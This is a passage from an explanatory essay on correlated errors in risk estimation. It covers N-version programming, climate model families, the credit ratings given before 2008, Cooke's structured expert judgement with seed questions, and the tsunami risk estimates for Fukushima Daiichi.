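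Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine versions failed on all of them too. If those two versions had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

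According to Knight and Leveson, some students had misunderstood the same piece of geometry, and the specification was not to blame. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, these students tested whether the angle at one point was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of the faults appeared in more than one version.

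Knight and Leveson suggested two explanations for why programmers make the same mistakes. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and testing may remove careless mistakes that only one programmer makes while leaving misconceptions that many share. If the second explanation is right, peer review may have a similar effect on risk models. It is good at removing mistakes that only one team would make, so the errors left in well-reviewed models may be more correlated than those present before review.

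Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. Their original conclusion, which applied to one small program, was that extra versions may help less than the theory predicts, not that they don't help.

In the published counts, a version chosen at random failed about 700 times in a million. In a random set of three versions, at least two failed together about 37 times in a million, so majority voting would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about 1 in a million, and voting would have cut failures by a factor of more than 600. Someone who assumed independence would have been right to use three versions but would have underestimated their failure rate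 under voting by a factor of more than 30.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that programmers have recently returned to experiments with N-version programming because language models make extra versions easier to produce. Extra versions are useful only to the extent that they contain different faults.

### Climate models with common ancestors

Nobody can yet check the main predictions of climate models or nuclear PRAs, but researchers can compare climate models with the past and present climate. About thirty models contributed to recent rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which collects results from modelling centres around the world. Scientists commonly use the spread of those results as a guide to how the climate might change.

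Many climate models are related. For example, the Australian model ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmospheric model as Britain's HadGEM3 family, according to *ClimateSet* (2023). In *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, Kuma and colleagues (2023) traced the ancestry of 167 models and identified 12 main families, whose members often have similar climate properties. The three largest families supply about 70% of the models in CMIP's sixth phase, up from 52% in the fifth, according to a 2024 summary of this work by PCIC, a Canadian climate institute (*Climate model genealogy and its relationship to modelled climate properties*).

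Annan and Hargreaves show that if the models' errors were independent and centred on the truth, nineteen models from an earlier phase would fix climate sensitivity (the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles) at 3.2 ± 0.3 °C with 95% confidence. Modellers could then make this range as narrow as they liked by building more models, without understanding the climate any better. In reality, different models get the present climate wrong in similar places, and their average keeps a persistent bias as the number of models grows.

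One remedy is to weight each family of models equally, instead of each model. Suppose four related models predict 5 °C of warming, and two others, each from its own family, predict 3 °C. The average of the six models is 4.3 °C, while the average of the three families is 3.7 °C. In actual climate models, weighting by family lowered the estimate of climate sensitivity and partly reconciled the estimates from the fifth and sixth phases of CMIP. This weighting prevents a model that many others derive from from dominating the result, but it can't correct an error that all the families share.

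The ancestry of climate models can be hard to trace, partly because many modelling centres do not publish their code. Other researchers therefore infer dependence from the results and give less weight to models with similar output. This can penalise models that agree because they are all accurate. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, also warn that two models can reach similar results through different mechanisms. They recommend testing any weighting scheme on data not used to choose the weights. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as quoted in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026), found that there is "no universal, robust method" for weighting the models.

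Counts of "effectively independent" climate models can easily be misleading. One analysis put the number at eight for the earlier set of models. If eight estimates were each equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the chance that they would all be too high or all be too low is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. The models' full range of 2.1 to 4.4 °C would then contain the true climate sensitivity with 99% confidence. Annan and Hargreaves find this implausible because all climate models share some limitations. The r in the formula has to be the correlation between the models' errors, which researchers cannot measure by comparing the models only with each other.

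### Credit ratings before 2008

A mortgage-backed security gives investors a claim on the payments from a pool of home loans. The claims have an order of priority, so the lowest absorb the first losses and the highest are supposed to be nearly safe. Before 2008, banks bundled many of the lower claims into new pools and ranked the claims on those pools in the same way, creating collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, graded all these products from AAA downwards.

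The agencies' grades agreed closely. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering*, studied CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. Of the portions that both Moody's and S&P had rated and at least one had graded AAA, 96.3% by value had an AAA grade from both.

The losses were far larger than the agencies had assumed. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie 2011) compares S&P's June 2006 assumptions with what happened to securities issued from 2005 to 2007 and backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers). The table shows four of the ten grades.

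| Grade | Assumed to default within three years | In default by July 2009 | Realised ÷ assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12.5 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |

The periods don't match exactly, since some securities were less than two years old in July 2009 and others more than four, but this can't explain hundredfold errors in the probabilities. Despite these errors, the grades were in the right order.

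Part of the error came from the two-step method that all three agencies used to rate CDOs. One group of analysts graded the mortgage securities, and another used those grades to rate the CDO. Both groups gave credit for diversification, although the securities already contained loans from across the country and pooling them added little further protection against a nationwide fall in house prices. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the agencies believed that if one security failed, a second was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

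S&P assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities. Around 2006, specialists at one agency tried estimating the correlation from the underlying mortgages and got about 0.8. Under the effective-number formula, a hundred securities are equivalent to about three independent ones at a correlation of 0.3, and to little more than one at 0.8. The specialists never wrote up the result because they knew their method was simplistic and they were not responsible for rating these CDOs.

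The agencies also had an incentive to agree, because the banks that created CDOs paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. Griffin and colleagues obtained the assumptions behind the ratings of 716 CDOs. Moody's and S&P differed by an average of 30% on the probability of default and 57% on the correlation between defaults. But when Moody's model justified a 10% larger AAA portion than S&P's model did, S&P tended to make its AAA portion about 7% larger than its own model supported. Moody's made smaller adjustments in the other direction.

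Investors accepted lower returns on AAA portions of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) that both Moody's and S&P had rated, but these defaulted more often than those rated by only one agency. The final grades concealed disagreements that helped predict later downgrades. When S&P had judged a CDO's assets to be riskier than Moody's had, S&P later downgraded that CDO more.

MacKenzie puts more weight on organisational habits than Griffin and colleagues do. His evidence is another complicated product, made from CDOs of company debt. A single group handled it from start to finish, and the agencies did examine its underlying assets. Both explanations may be right. Either way, a second AAA grade added much less evidence than it would have if the agencies had reached their grades independently.

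### The case for using dependent estimates anyway

A second estimate can be useful even if its errors are correlated with those of the first. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, averaging them reduces the error variance by a quarter. The average of the climate models generally matches observations better than most of the individual models do, and perhaps better than all of them. Voting among Knight and Leveson's programs would have helped, despite their common faults. Jebeile and Barberousse (2021) argue in *Model spread and progress in climate modelling* that making models more independent does more to improve such averages than making them agree.

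Disagreement between teams is informative whether or not their errors are related. Shared errors move estimates together, so they cannot explain why the teams in the ASSURANCE project gave such different frequencies for the same accident. Wide disagreement is even more worrying among teams that share data, because sharing data should bring their estimates closer together. If their answers typically differ from the average by a factor of ten and r = 0.5, the formula implies that each team is typically wrong by a factor of about 26.

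These arguments justify commissioning several analyses and averaging them, but they don't justify the narrow error range that comes from assuming independence. If r, the correlation between the teams' errors, is unknown, a cautious analyst can report the result for several values. For ten teams that are each typically off by a factor of ten, the average would typically be off by a factor of 2 if r = 0, 5.5 if r = 0.5, and nearly 9 if r = 0.9. A decision that is safe only if the error is below a factor of 3 therefore depends on the teams' errors being nearly independent, and someone needs to defend that assumption.

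### Testing for dependence

An audit of the teams' data can give a rough value for r. In the lost-grid example, the more likely route to core damage depends on how often the grid connection fails, how often the generators fail, and how often operators miss the deadline. Suppose these three numbers are equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale, and six teams take the generator figure from the same database but obtain the others independently. One third of the variance in each team's error is then common to all, so r = 1/3 and the six teams count as 2.25 independent teams. If they also share the figure for operators, r = 2/3 and they count as 1.4. Both results are probably too high, because the calculation leaves out any mistakes the teams share in the structure of the event tree.

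Common training is harder to measure. Knight and Leveson's programmers came from two universities and had varied backgrounds, but they gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts of the problem were hardest. Organisers of a comparison exercise could ask analysts which parts they found hardest, and which handbooks and courses they learned from, before the teams see each other's results. Shared errors are most likely where everyone reports the same difficulty. The same concern applies to AI systems used as estimators, which may have learned from much the same text.

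To test for common structure, one team can rebuild part of the model from lower-level evidence, as the rating agency's specialists did when they started from the mortgages. The team can also replace a component that several models share and see how far their results move. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a study of climate models in which sharing even one component, such as the ocean model, made the results measurably more alike.

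The most direct test is whether errors coincide on questions that can be checked. Cooke and Kallen describe a simple version using seed questions, in which each expert scores 1 when their middle estimate is above the true value and −1 when it is below, and the analyst correlates the experts' scores. In one of the studies they examined, every pair of experts had a positive correlation. If two experts are each too high on half of ten questions and err in the same direction on eight, the correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Ten questions are too few to be sure that the errors are related, since experts whose errors were unrelated would match on eight or more about 5% of the time.

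This test cannot detect a bias that two experts share on every question. If an expert always underestimates, that expert's scores never vary and the correlation is undefined. Analysts therefore also need to check the average direction of the errors.

Errors on rare events may also be correlated differently from errors on the test questions. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. If two programs each fail once in a million runs, independence implies that they fail together once in a trillion. By the 3/n rule, confirming a rate that low would take about three trillion runs without a joint failure.

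## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

When analysts can't get a number for a PRA from failure records, they ask experts to estimate it. Comparing the experts' answers shows how much they disagree, but not whose answers deserve more trust. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed a method for judging this, now known as the classical model. The analyst tests the experts on seed questions, whose answers are known to the analyst but not to the experts, and then gives more weight to the experts who did well.

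*Elicitation in the Classical Model* (Quigley, Colson and colleagues, 2018) describes these as questions from the experts' own field whose answers the experts do not know. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness. The organisers asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200.

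### How the scoring works

For each seed question, the expert gives three numbers, called quantiles. In the expert's judgment, the true value should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one (the median), and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The outer two numbers mark a 90% range. The three numbers create four intervals, which should contain the true value with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

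After N questions, the analyst works out the share of true values that fell in each interval, s₁ to s₄, and compares these with the expected shares, p₁ to p₄. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for the gap between them:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. T is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose probabilities were right would get a T at least this large by luck:

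C = P(χ² ≥ T)

Here χ² has a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals. A score near 0 means a well-calibrated expert would rarely do this badly by chance.

Suppose two experts answer the same ten questions.

| Interval | Expected true values | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Between the 5% quantile and the median | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
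| Between the median and the 95% quantile | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

For expert A,

T = 20 × [2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45)] ≈ 15.0

which gives a calibration score of about 0.002. For expert B,

T = 20 × [2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89

and the score is about 0.83. This is the highest score possible with ten questions, because half a true value cannot fall in an interval. Expert A is overconfident, since six of the ten true values lay outside ranges that should have contained nine of them. The score also detects bias. If an expert's ranges contained all ten true values, but every one was above the median, the score would be about 0.001.

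An expert could avoid overconfidence by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the analyst also calculates an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at both ends. If rₖ is the fraction of this background interval that the expert's k-th interval covers, the information score for the question is

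I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

The expert's overall score is the average of I over all the questions. It is higher when the expert concentrates probability in a narrower range. Suppose the background interval for a question runs from 0 to 100. Expert A gives quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, and expert B gives 30, 50 and 70. Expert A's range is half as wide as expert B's, and A scores about twice as high, 1.15 compared with 0.55.

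The weight of each expert is the product of the two scores, unless the calibration score is below a cut-off α:

w = C × I if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

The analyst divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. If the two experts' information scores were the same on every question, A's product would be 0.002 and B's would be 0.46. B would then have 99.5% of the weight without a cut-off, and all of it with a cut-off of 0.05.

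Expert A's narrower ranges hardly matter here. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) explains that this is deliberate. Information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so experts cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. The cut-off ensures that experts can expect the best score in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The theory does not determine how high the cut-off should be. Analysts often choose the value that gives the combined answer the highest product of calibration and information scores, and this usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

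To combine the answers, the analyst averages the experts' probability distributions, not their quantiles. Cooke and his co-authors show why with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's own range even though both consider those values very unlikely. Averaging the distributions instead keeps most of the probability in the two original ranges.

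### How much ten questions can tell

Studies usually use ten seed questions. Cooke acknowledges that ten can identify only large differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise that avoids overburdening them. The chi-square formula is also an approximation, and *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) describes it as not very accurate for the usual number of questions. The difference between scores of 0.4 and 0.6 therefore means little.

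The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is a more serious problem. One study of political violence had 21 seed questions, eight of which were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If 2016 was unusually violent everywhere, an expert could get all eight wrong for that one reason. Calleo estimated that the 21 questions carried as much information as about 11 independent ones, with a range of 8 to 15 depending on how Calleo accounted for the links between them. In simulations with strongly related questions, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have.

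The correction can be as simple as multiplying T by the effective number of questions divided by the actual number. If expert A's ten questions had an effective number of five, T would fall from 15.0 to 7.5 and the calibration score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.06, enough to pass a cut-off of 0.05.

Even so, most of the experts tested have scored poorly on questions about their own fields. About three-quarters of the 530 experts whom Cooke and colleagues reviewed had calibration scores below 0.05. Calleo found the same in an overlapping set of 453 experts, and just over half of those would still score below 0.05 if each set of questions were counted as half as many. An analyst who takes an untested expert's 90% range at face value will usually be too confident.

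### Do the weights work on new questions?

Cooke and Louis Goossens published the data from 45 studies in 2008 as the Delft expert judgement database, so other researchers could test the method. By 2022 Cooke had collected another 58 studies, with 615 experts and 693 seed questions. In 53 of the 58, weighting the experts by performance gave a higher product of calibration and information than weighting them equally.

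This comparison favours the method because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. It also uses the same formula for both, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out. A fairer test sets the weights on some of the seed questions and judges the result on the rest.

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Clemen was the first to raise this issue. He left out one question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in nine, which could easily have been luck. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke checked half of these results and confirmed them, but preferred a different test. He took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, split each set in half, and used each half to predict the other. Later, Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every possible split in 62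 studies. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke corrected the code from Eggstaff's team and applied it to 33 newer studies, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended this set to 49.

| How the researchers split the seed questions | Performance weights did better | Probability of this many successes if they were no better |
|---|---|---|
| Left out one at a time | 9 of 14 studies | 0.21 |
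| Two halves, each predicting the other | 20 of 26 halves | 0.005 |
| Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies | 0.0002 |
| 80% to set the weights, 20% to test them | 26 of 33 studies | 0.0007 |
| The same, with more studies | 42 of 49 studies | 0.0000002 |

For the split halves, Cooke gives a probability of 0.0012, but that is the figure for 21 or more successes. Many of the studies appear in more than one row, so the rows are not independent evidence. Colson and Cooke report that two other researchers, Lin and Cheng, found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. They add that Lin and Cheng's figures differ from those of the standard software.

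Colson and Cooke argue that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. They imagine a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, and the other gives it 0.2. Weighted by how well they predicted the tosses, the two experts count equally, and the combined probability of tails is 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other. The combined probability of tails falls to

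0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

just when the method has to predict a tail. Leaving out a head does the same in reverse. The bias is real in this example, but an exact tie is where the effect is strongest, so the example does not establish how much the bias mattered in Clemen's 14 studies.

Together, the tests are good evidence that performance weights usually produce a higher product of the calibration and information scores on new questions. The improvement comes from narrower ranges, which more than make up for slightly lower calibration. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Both results are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated source would average about 0.5. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights roughly doubled the information score.

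The tests are also poor at detecting bad calibration. With ten seed questions, eight set the weights and only two test them. An expert whose ranges miss half the true values scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.94 on two questions, but only about 0.01 on ten. A combination with narrow ranges can win a test on two questions even if its ranges would miss the true value too often over many questions. This matters for risk models because a regulator may care more about the upper end of a range than about its width.

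Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested whether some experts are really better than others or just luckier, using a method that did not require splitting up the questions. For each question, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers to create a panel of imaginary experts, and they repeated this 1,000 times for each study. If experts differed only by luck, the real panels should have resembled the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, whereas luck alone would have produced two or three such studies. The differences therefore seem to be real in most panels, although the results suggest that about one panel in five may have had no real differences.

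Cooke developed the method and is an author of most of the favourable tests. Some support comes from tests that measure performance differently. When Rongen and colleagues measured calibration in five ways, performance weights did better than equal weights on four. In Calleo's simulations of panels where some experts were better than others, performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the usual optimised cut-off, the result ranged from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase. This suggests that keeping several good experts is better than relying on the one or two with the best scores.

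Much of the benefit may also be available without seed questions. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting a single best estimate from a panel. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.46 times as large as those from averaging their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from performance weights. By these figures, most of the improvement comes from asking experts for ranges and averaging the full distributions. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, even though they were tested on the same questions used to set them.

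Clemen also asked whether the method gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on every question. This is a fair worry because the calibration score depends only on the totals. An expert could give nine ranges too wide to fail and one that is sure to miss, and still look well calibrated. Cooke replied that scoring each question separately can have worse results. He imagined two forecasters who each give probabilities of rain for 1,000 days: 5% for 100 days, 15% for another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the predicted share of days. For the second, it never rains on days given a probability below 50% and always rains on the rest. A standard score for individual forecasts gives the second forecaster the better result, 0.835 against 0.665, although the second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong.

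The example also supports Clemen's position, because it shows that good calibration is not the same as knowing a lot about the subject. The second forecaster knew exactly which days would be wet, and anyone who noticed the pattern would prefer those forecasts.

### Nuclear panels without scores

Nuclear analysts have used seed questions, for example in a joint European-American study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, done in the 1990s. But two of the most influential uses of experts in nuclear safety did not include them.

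One was NUREG-1150, the NRC's study of five plants. The NRC assembled panels of specialists to judge matters that neither experiments nor computer codes could settle, such as the pressure at which a containment would fail. The specialists practised expressing uncertainty as probabilities, discussed the evidence together, and then gave their judgements individually. The analysts averaged the specialists' distributions with equal weights.

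The other began in the 1980s, when Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and EPRI each estimated how often strong earthquake shaking would hit nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States and got widely different results for many of them. Livermore's averages depended heavily on one ground-motion expert, much as one team dominated the estimates for the truck arm in the ammonia exercise. The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, a former member of the Lewis group. The committee concluded that many of the problems came from how the studies had used their experts, and in 1997 it recommended a new process.

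In a SSHAC study, an integrator collects the data, hears from the supporters of competing models, and builds a probability distribution. The distribution is meant to represent the centre, body and range of the views that informed specialists would hold if they had all studied the same evidence. Later guidance uses "technically defensible interpretations" instead of "views". The process has four levels, ranging from a small team that reviews the literature to a panel of experts who meet in a series of workshops and each evaluate all the models, including those they disagree with. In the larger studies, peer reviewers follow the work from the start.

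A SSHAC study estimates what well-informed specialists would believe, whereas the classical model tests which specialists' probabilities have matched reality. If a whole field is overconfident, an accurate account of its opinions will be too. A SSHAC integrator can notice that a model fits the data badly, but no step in the process measures whether the experts' 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time. This is a serious gap because most experts do badly on seed questions.

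Defenders of SSHAC reasonably reply that seed questions about past earthquakes would not necessarily identify the best judges of shaking so strong that it occurs once in 10,000 years. They add that a regulator would find it hard to justify a hazard estimate that rests on one expert's opinion because nine others did worse on ten questions. The workshops also make experts explain and defend their reasoning, which scoring does not require. An integrator could still ask seed questions as well and publish the scores beside the results, even if the scores do not affect the weights.

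### From the seed questions to the real question

Performance weights are justified only if experts who do better on the seed questions will also do better on the question of interest. For this to be true, the scores must reflect lasting differences between experts, those differences must carry over to new questions of the same kind, and the question of interest must be of that kind.

The shuffling test supports the first of these claims, and the tests on left-out questions support the second. The database can hardly test the third, because analysts seldom learn the answer to the question of interest. A left-out seed question is also only partly new, because the same organisers chose it and the experts answered it in the same study as the other seed questions. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their out-of-sample results might not extend to the question of interest if factors specific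 to the seed questions caused the differences in performance.

Some evidence suggests that the scores measure knowledge of a field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning* describes an experiment in which Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers scored significantly better on technical questions, for both calibration and information. This is a reason to choose seed questions on topics close to the real question rather than from an almanac.

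In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the seed questions closely matched the forecasting questions. Experts estimated how food prices would change under different forms of Brexit, and the seed questions were about past changes in food prices. Both sets used the same units and required experts to weigh many of the same influences. An expert whose ranges for past price changes were far too narrow would probably give ranges that were too narrow for future ones. The match was not perfect, because the scenarios involved trade conditions that the historical prices did not reflect.

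Other results suggest that the choice of questions matters a great deal. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examines a study in which 20 experts answered 16 seed questions about ice sheets. For each answer, the paper records where the true value fell in the expert's distribution, from 0 (far below what the expert expected) to 1 (far above). Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. On two questions, the average position was about 0.94, so nearly the whole panel had guessed too low.

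This shows that the experts tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Weights cannot correct an error that every expert shares. If the question of interest resembles the two on which nearly everyone guessed too low, even the expert with the best record will probably guess too low. The experts could still differ in quality, because someone who is often far too high and equally often far too low has the same average position as someone who is well calibrated.

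The match can vary within a single PRA, such as the one for the lost-grid plant. If experts are estimating how often its generators will fail to start, records from similar plants provide dozens of seed questions about the same kind of machine, so a good score is a strong reason to trust an expert's range. The organisers could use simulator results to score experts on the chance that operators restore power too late, although simulator crews face similar pressure but know that nobody is in danger. Those scores would still be useful, since they would have identified the teams at Halden that were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. No comparable question with a known answer exists for the core damage frequency itself.

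### When nothing resembles the target

With ten seed questions, the classical model tests whether true values fall outside an expert's 90% range about 10% of the time, but not whether events the expert calls one-in-100,000 are that rare. By the 3/n rule, even if none of 1,000 such events happened, their true probability could still be 300 times the expert's estimate.

Analysts can ask experts for a range for the frequency of a rare event, as they do for pump failures, but the two estimates require different reasoning. An expert on pumps has seen many of them fail and has learned from earlier mistakes, whereas nobody has had that kind of feedback about core damage at a particular plant. An estimate of core damage frequency also depends on whether the expert has thought of all the ways the accident could happen, which a question about the failure rate of a known component does not test. Adding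 more seed questions about pumps would measure the experts' skill with pumps more precisely, but would not make that skill more relevant to estimating core damage.

Using the scores anyway can have a large effect on the result. Suppose experts A and B from the worked example estimate a core damage frequency, and A's mean is 1 × 10⁻⁴ a year while B's is 1 × 10⁻⁶. Equal weights give an average of

0.5 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year

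Performance weights give

0.0045 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.9955 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year

which is about 35 times lower. If the seed questions were about pumps, the difference between a worrying plant and a very safe one would depend on whether skill with pumps extends to whole accidents.

If seed scores do not predict accuracy on the rare event, dropping experts also throws away information. Suppose ten experts are equally good at judging the rare event, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of all ten then has 55% of the error variance of a single expert, by the formula for averaging dependent estimates. An analyst who keeps only the expert with the best seed score loses that reduction in error variance.

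Seed questions still have some use here, because a bad score is probably more informative than a good one. Expert A's ranges missed six true values out of ten in a familiar field with plenty of data. There is little reason to expect A's ranges to be more reliable on a question with no data, so an analyst has good reason to widen them or ask how A arrived at them. Expert B's good score shows only that B can recognise the limits of B's knowledge on a familiar subject, which is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy estimate of a rare accident.

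Analysts can also score experts on the parts of a problem with known answers, such as component failures and repair times, and use the resulting weights only for those parts. For the rest, they can publish two results, one with equal weights and one with performance weights. If both results lead to the same decision, nobody has to settle whether skill on the scored questions transfers to the others. If they differ by a factor of 35, whoever chooses the weights is in effect making the decision, and should have to defend that choice separately from the scores.

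## Accidents and hazards that the models left out

A risk model suffers a completeness failure when the accident that happens is missing from it, however sound the rest of the calculation. If λ₁ is the combined frequency of the accidents that the analysts included and λ₂ is the combined frequency of the ones they left out, the true frequency is

λ = λ₁ + λ₂

and the published figure estimates only λ₁. Its error range also covers only λ₁, so a reader can't tell from the result whether λ₂ is negligible or a hundred times larger.

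A risk model can leave out an accident because nobody knew it was possible, because analysts knew about it but kept it outside the model's scope, or because someone had estimated the danger and the people in charge did not act. Research might identify unknown accidents, and a broader standard might bring known ones into scope, but neither ensures that anyone acts on the results. All three explanations have some support in the case of Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in March 2011.

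### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima Daiichi

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), obtained its first permit in 1966. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), TEPCO designed the plant for a water level of 3.122 metres, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached in 1960 at a port 50 kilometres away. The seawater pumps stood on ground 4 metres above the reference sea level, and the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres. Most of the emergency generators, batteries and switchgear were on the lower floors of those buildings.

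| Year | Basis of the estimate | Highest water level | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 m | Used it as the design basis |
| 2002 | Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method | 5.7 m | Raised seawater pumps |
| 2006 | Trial of a probabilistic method | Over 10 m, once in 100,000 to 1 million years | Presented it at a conference |
| 2008 | Trial with a large earthquake off Fukushima | 15.7 m | Asked for a review of the assumption |
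| 2008 | Trial with a repeat of a tsunami in the year 869 | 9.2 m | Looked for sediment from that tsunami |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method with newer seabed data | 6.1 m | Raised seawater pumps again |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1 m, flooding the site to 15.5 m | |

The estimates differ so much mainly because the analysts made different assumptions about where earthquakes could happen. The civil engineers' method placed large earthquakes only where historical records showed them, and the records showed none in the part of the Japan Trench facing Fukushima. None of the 145 simulations TEPCO ran in 2002 included an earthquake there. But in July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion judged that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along the trench. Another government council decided against planning for one off Fukushima, because it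 was unclear whether earthquakes could start where none had occurred before.

*Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* (2006) treated these disagreements as uncertainty and weighted the alternatives. Its abstract says that a tsunami could exceed a plant's design height. But TEPCO regarded the study as a test of the method and did not interpret the result as the actual frequency of tsunamis at the site.

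In 2008 TEPCO applied the Headquarters' view by taking a model of an 1896 earthquake that had occurred further north and moving it to the trench off Fukushima. The calculated water level was 9.3 metres at the pumps of Units 1 to 4 and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. TEPCO later called these assumptions hypothetical, because the civil engineers' method did not include such a tsunami and there was no agreed model of its source.

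TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011) records that in 2009 the company asked the civil engineers to review the sources, that a member of an official working group brought up the tsunami of 869 that year, and that TEPCO then surveyed the coast for sediment until March 2010. According to *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012), TEPCO did not report the 2008 simulations to the regulator until a meeting on 7 March 2011. Officials and utilities discussed a worst-case scenario at that meeting, according to *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012).

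Four days later, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid. The emergency generators started as designed, but the tsunami arrived about 46 minutes after the earthquake and disabled all but one of them. It also flooded switchgear and batteries and wrecked the pumps that carried heat to the sea.

### What the published risk figures covered

Four months earlier, TEPCO had published a new core damage frequency for Unit 1 of 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or one accident in about 26 million years. The figures for Units 2 to 4 ranged from 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. All of these are even lower than the roughly 1 × 10⁻⁶ that the National Research Council gave for the plant.

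Like that figure, they covered only internal events. Besides tsunamis, they left out fires, floods, earthquakes and accidents at several reactors at once. The analysts modelled a loss of all alternating-current power, much like the lost-grid example, but it contributed only 6% of the total for Unit 1. They assumed a 95% chance that outside power would return within half an hour, and that a neighbouring reactor could supply electricity if it did not. Those assumptions may be reasonable when one reactor's generators fail, but not when a wave floods the whole site.

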